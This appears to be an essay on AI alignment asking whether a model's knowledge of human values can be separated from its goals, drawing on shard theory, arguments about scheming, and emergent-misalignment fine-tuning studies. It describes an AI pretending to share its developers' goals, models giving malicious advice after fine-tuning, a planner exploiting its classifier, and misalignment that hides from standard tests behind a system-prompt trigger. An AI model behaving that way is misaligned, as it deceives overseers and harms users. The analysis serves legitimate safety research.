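Tidier representations have not clearly led to edits with fewer side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, one method had a combined side-effect score of 0.11 in a model with 2 billion weights and 0.12 in one with 9 billion, for similar intended effects. Ong and colleagues found about 22 side effects per steered behaviour in Gemma 3 4B and 32 in the 12B version, but they steered the two models over different ranges, so the counts don't fairly test the effect of scale. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger models. This may be because larger models hold the same information in several places, or only because a single added vector has less influence among so many other computations.

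*Capsule Lens* (2026) found that concepts in a small Qwen model became more entangled towards the later layers, so a comparison of entanglement in two models may depend on which layers the researchers choose.

Scale probably reduces interference between stored features, and there is some evidence that it makes concepts more distinct. There is no good evidence yet that it makes the computation easier to edit one part at a time, and all the models in these comparisons are much smaller than the most capable ones. Kumar and colleagues add that even if plentiful data unify a representation, it may remain fractured where data are scarce. A system could then appear to have a single goal in familiar situations but act on a collection of separate habits in unfamiliar ones.

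## How much separation understanding without caring requires

If a network's knowledge and goals are tangled together, it may seem that the network couldn't understand human values without caring about them. But the claim that an AI could do so rests on a short argument that needs very little separation:

1. A capable system will represent what people value, because it has to predict people and deal with them.
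2. Representing what people value does not settle what the system acts to bring about.
3. So a capable system may know what people value and not care.

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, gave the argument its slogan. It answered critics such as Richard Loosemore, who thought an AI confused enough to take "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would never have become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand the wish, probably better than the person who made it, but denied that understanding it would give the AI the goal of granting it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes the same view to Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, the AI would know that its programmers now regard their instruction as a mistake, but would keep following it because nobody had programmed it to want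 what they want.

Bensinger also expected this outcome, because programmers have to write the goal of the first version of the system before it is intelligent enough to understand what they mean. This reason is weaker now because language models learn a great deal about human values from text before developers train them to behave in a particular way, and that training can build on what they already know. This may make it easier to produce a system that cares, but it doesn't affect the second premise.

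### The two premises

The first premise is plausible for any system that works with people, and language models already answer questions about human values well. It is less plausible for a system that only designs circuits, because an agent doesn't need to make distinctions that don't affect how well it achieves its goals.

To see why the second premise is plausible, suppose the map agent's map also marks the cells where residents want quiet. The agent's search routine only counts moves, so the agent walks through those cells whenever they are on a shortest route, and deleting the marks would not change its journeys.

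Capable systems often need to represent a desire that they don't share. A chess program that predicts that its opponent wants to promote a pawn uses the prediction to stop the pawn. If representing a desire meant having it, the program would try to help the pawn and stop it at the same time, and it would play badly. The same goes for a system that has to negotiate, or to predict two people who want opposite things. So capability gives a reason to expect some separation between representing what others want and wanting it. This separation doesn't require the system to store its own goal in a dedicated place, and it doesn't show that anyone could change that goal.

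### What each conclusion requires

The argument concludes only that such a system is possible. People often draw stronger conclusions from it, and these need more separation.

| Conclusion | Weakest separation that suffices |
|---|---|
| Knowledge does not guarantee motivation | Knowledge of human values is recoverable from a system that does not act on it |
| Motivation can change while knowledge stays | What the system pursues is separately editable by some process, perhaps by retraining the whole network |
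| A goal persists as capability grows | Knowledge is separately editable, so the system can learn more and still pursue the same thing |
| Any goal can be installed at little cost | All the planning machinery is retargetable to any goal, and the goal is cheap to edit |
| A bad goal can be repaired by editing it | The goal is recoverable, and separately editable everywhere it acts; the machinery is retargetable to at least one acceptable goal |

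None of the five strictly requires the goal to be localised, although a goal stored in one place is easier to find and check.

Separate agents can have different goals and nearly the same knowledge, as the two MountainCar agents did. This fits the claim that knowledge doesn't guarantee motivation, but it doesn't show that one agent could change its goal without losing its knowledge.

A clean division between world model and objective can make it harder for a goal to persist when the world model changes. Suppose someone gives the map agent a better map, in which the cells are numbered column by column instead of row by row. The memory slot still contains 73, but that number now refers to the cell that used to be 37, so the agent goes to the wrong place. For the goal to survive, the slot would have to change with the map. A system whose goal refers to "what people want" faces the same problem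 whenever it revises its concept of wanting.

Beren Millidge's argument that flexibility takes a lot of resources counts directly only against the claim that any goal can be installed with few resources. Understanding without caring requires just one capable system with the wrong goal, even if that system could not pursue any other goal well.

### Three kinds of agent

The map agent is the most favourable case for all five conclusions, but even here one does not fully hold. Its goal slot accepts only cell numbers, so nobody can install "keep out of sight" or "do what the residents want" without building new machinery. The other four hold. The agent can represent where people want quiet without acting on that information, and changing its goal erases nothing it has learned. It can also learn about new corridors without changing its destination, as long as the cell numbering stays the same.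 Repairing its goal takes one edit.

Many people doubt that trained networks will look like this, and shard theory describes an alternative. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions that past rewards formed and particular contexts activate. For example, when someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the smile triggers a reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell the joke, and over time this produces an influence in favour of friendship that becomes active around friends. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for and against plans, all of which draw on the same model of the world. The maze agent, with its separate pulls towards nearby cheese and the top right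 corner, fits this description fairly well.

An agent made of shards can easily know something without caring about it. If no reward ever connected the residents' wish for quiet with one of its drives, the wish is only a fact in its world model. The agent can also care in some situations and not in others. It might move quietly past a resident it can see but make noise outside a closed door, even though it knows someone is asleep inside. The question of whether it cares then has no single answer, and tests in familiar situations could make it seem more caring than it is.

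Further training could change the agent's motivation by strengthening one drive, while leaving its map unchanged. It is much more doubtful that its motivation would persist as it became more capable, because it would meet new situations where its drives may balance differently. A contributor to the discussion of *shard theory is it true for humans* thinks the theory is correct for very basic reinforcement learning systems, but wonders whether larger ones that run for longer might develop higher-level goals. If they did, they would become more like the map agent. Otherwise, repairing the agent would mean finding and changing every drive that matters, and there would be no easy way to install an arbitrary goal.

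Shard theory is hard to test because nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to say how many neurons it has or how to tell it apart from any other habit. It is also mainly a theory about people, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation.

An agent could understand what people want without caring about it even if nobody could alter its knowledge and its evaluation separately. Any change to what such an agent pursues would destroy much of what it knows, and any change to what it knows would alter what it pursues. Suppose the agent learned during training that corridors where people want quiet are usually empty, so it can move faster there, and it now seeks them out. Its knowledge of what people want leads it to disturb them, and nobody can stop it without erasing that knowledge.

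The argument's conclusion is true of this agent, but none of the four stronger conclusions are. Its goals are unlikely to survive much learning, and nobody can easily replace them or repair them. The argument would fail only for an agent in which representing what people value always led to acting for it. Such an agent would be bad at chess, because representing its opponent's aim of winning would lead it to help the opponent win.

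### Whether goals are inner objects at all

A more radical objection is that talk of a system's goal doesn't refer to anything inside the system. Belrose and Pope (2024) make this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, while attacking an argument about *scheming*. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. Proponents of the argument claim that training is more likely to produce a schemer because a great many goals are compatible with scheming and only a few with honest good behaviour.

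Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers give wrong answers to the rest, but trained networks often get the rest right. They conclude that we can't predict what training produces by counting the possibilities with some property.

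Someone might reply that goals come before behaviour and explain it, so counting goals makes sense even if counting behaviours doesn't. Belrose and Pope call this view *goal realism*. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and that "goal" is a label people may attach to the resulting pattern of behaviour. Belrose later called this part of their essay "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accepted some form of counting. Turner quotes the essay at length in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and agrees that the counting argument provides practically no evidence for scheming.

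One of their arguments against goal realism relies on Millidge's point about efficiency and on the observation that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. Commenters replied that a network trained as a whole can still become modular, as animals did through evolution. But ordinary training mostly lacks the conditions that make simulated evolution produce modules, which weakens this reply.

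A second argument is that an inner objective might have little effect on what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital's planning system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is small, the chosen plan depends mostly on what the language model tends to generate. If N is very large, they expect the system to find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. They see no reason to expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrators.

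This is a good argument against assuming that a system will scheme skillfully to satisfy whatever scores its plans internally. However, the hospital system is also a case of understanding without caring. Its language model could explain that patients come to hospital for treatment, but that explanation doesn't affect which plan the system chooses.

Belrose and Pope's third argument responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who claimed that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. They answer that there is no precise inner aim to determine. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

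Whether a frog aims at flies or at small dark dots makes no difference while the only dots around it are flies, but if someone surrounds it with black pellets, the difference decides whether it snaps at them. A reductionist can describe this without mentioning aims, as a tendency to snap at dots. A capable system that behaves well only in familiar situations poses the same risk whether or not we describe it as having aims.

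Other replies challenge the essay's philosophy and its counting. Goals can be reduced to something more basic without being reduced to behaviour. For example, the 73 in the map agent's slot is a physical state of its memory, and it causes the behaviour. Some commenters preferred to count settings of a network's weights, as Wentworth does, because this method correctly predicts that networks generalise. Another commenter asked why this count would favour a wide range of goals over the simplest goal that fits the training. This question is a serious difficulty for the argument about scheming.

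Even if goal reductionism is right, the argument for understanding without caring survives if "it knows but doesn't care" means that a system answers questions about human values correctly but doesn't act accordingly. Reductionism is a stronger objection to the idea of a single goal that persists through every change in the system, or that someone could find and replace. Belrose and Pope also expect an AI's behaviour to resemble the behaviour in its training data. That is a reason to think the gap between knowing and caring will be small in practice, but it doesn't rule out a gap.

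### Emergent misalignment

Experiments have tested whether a language model's behaviour can change while its knowledge stays the same. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of such answers was 20 per cent on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

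In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. They also found that training had increased the activity of a feature that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

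Training on insecure code changed models' conduct well beyond coding, which suggests that many kinds of conduct depend on something shared rather than on unconnected habits. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted activations in overlapping ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. But a persona is not necessarily an objective, because a model can answer as a villain would without ranking outcomes or planning to bring any of them about.

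Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It appeared late in training, and stopping early avoided it while preserving an average of 93 per cent of what the models had learned about the task.

Most measurements show little loss of knowledge. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code. GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100, and the other three models' scores also fell substantially. None of the four did detectably worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. But Costa and Vicente used only 228 MMLU questions, so a loss of two or three percentage points could have gone undetected.

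Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found changes in both directions. They fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on answers written in a malicious character. The models became misaligned, and their MMLU scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered the scores but produced almost no misalignment. So conduct changed without much loss of knowledge, and knowledge declined without much change in conduct. (Wang and colleagues did get misalignment from incorrect advice, perhaps because their models were larger.)

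The argument is about knowledge of what people value, which MMLU does not test. Costa and Vicente also asked models to answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before training, 48 per cent after training on secure code, and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also became less varied. These models may have lost some understanding of how people differ, even though their general knowledge was intact. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, likewise warn that the usual evaluations can confuse misalignment with a loss of capability.

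Knowledge and behaviour can also affect each other. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers with no harmful content. As the training answers to mathematics problems became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 to over 60 per cent, with little loss of general capability. The model stated false answers but still assigned a higher probability to the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

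The researchers then trained the model on single false facts in two ways. The first dataset came from instructions to assert the fact and never admit that it was false, and the second described a world in which it was true. The second dataset produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, and the model usually came to believe the fact more. Actually changing a model's beliefs therefore seems to disturb its conduct less than training it to contradict them. But developers who update a deployed model may not know which they are doing, and filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the data.

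### What entanglement would change

If a network's world model and objective were entangled, it would be harder to give the network an arbitrary goal, and any goal it had would be less likely to persist as it learned. This counts against predictions that a future AI will keep one fixed, alien goal however much it learns. Developers who had given a system good goals would also find it harder to preserve them.

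Entanglement would weaken the basic argument only if it connected knowledge of what people value with a tendency to promote it. Training on human text and on examples of good conduct may create such a connection. Emergent misalignment suggests that the connection is easy to break in some current models. A few thousand training examples were enough to make them give malicious advice, which depends on knowing what harms people.

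If a bad goal is instead entangled with useful knowledge, the entanglement only makes the system harder to correct. Developers would have to choose between a capable system with a bad goal and a safer one that had lost some of its abilities, and competition would push them towards the first. The imagined agent that seeks out quiet corridors is an extreme case. The Craftax agent is more encouraging because small edits to its weights redirected it, though each edit redirected it to only one goal.

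Retraining can sometimes fix a model's behavior without anyone identifying a goal in it. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But a repaired model could pass the standard tests and still be misaligned in other situations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned on standard tests, but a system prompt about coding brought the misalignment back. The more insecure code the mixture contained, the more misaligned the answers were.

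Entanglement could also protect a good goal, if removing the goal would ruin the system. Current training does not seem to provide this protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, even though some had learned from their pretraining data to behave much better than others.
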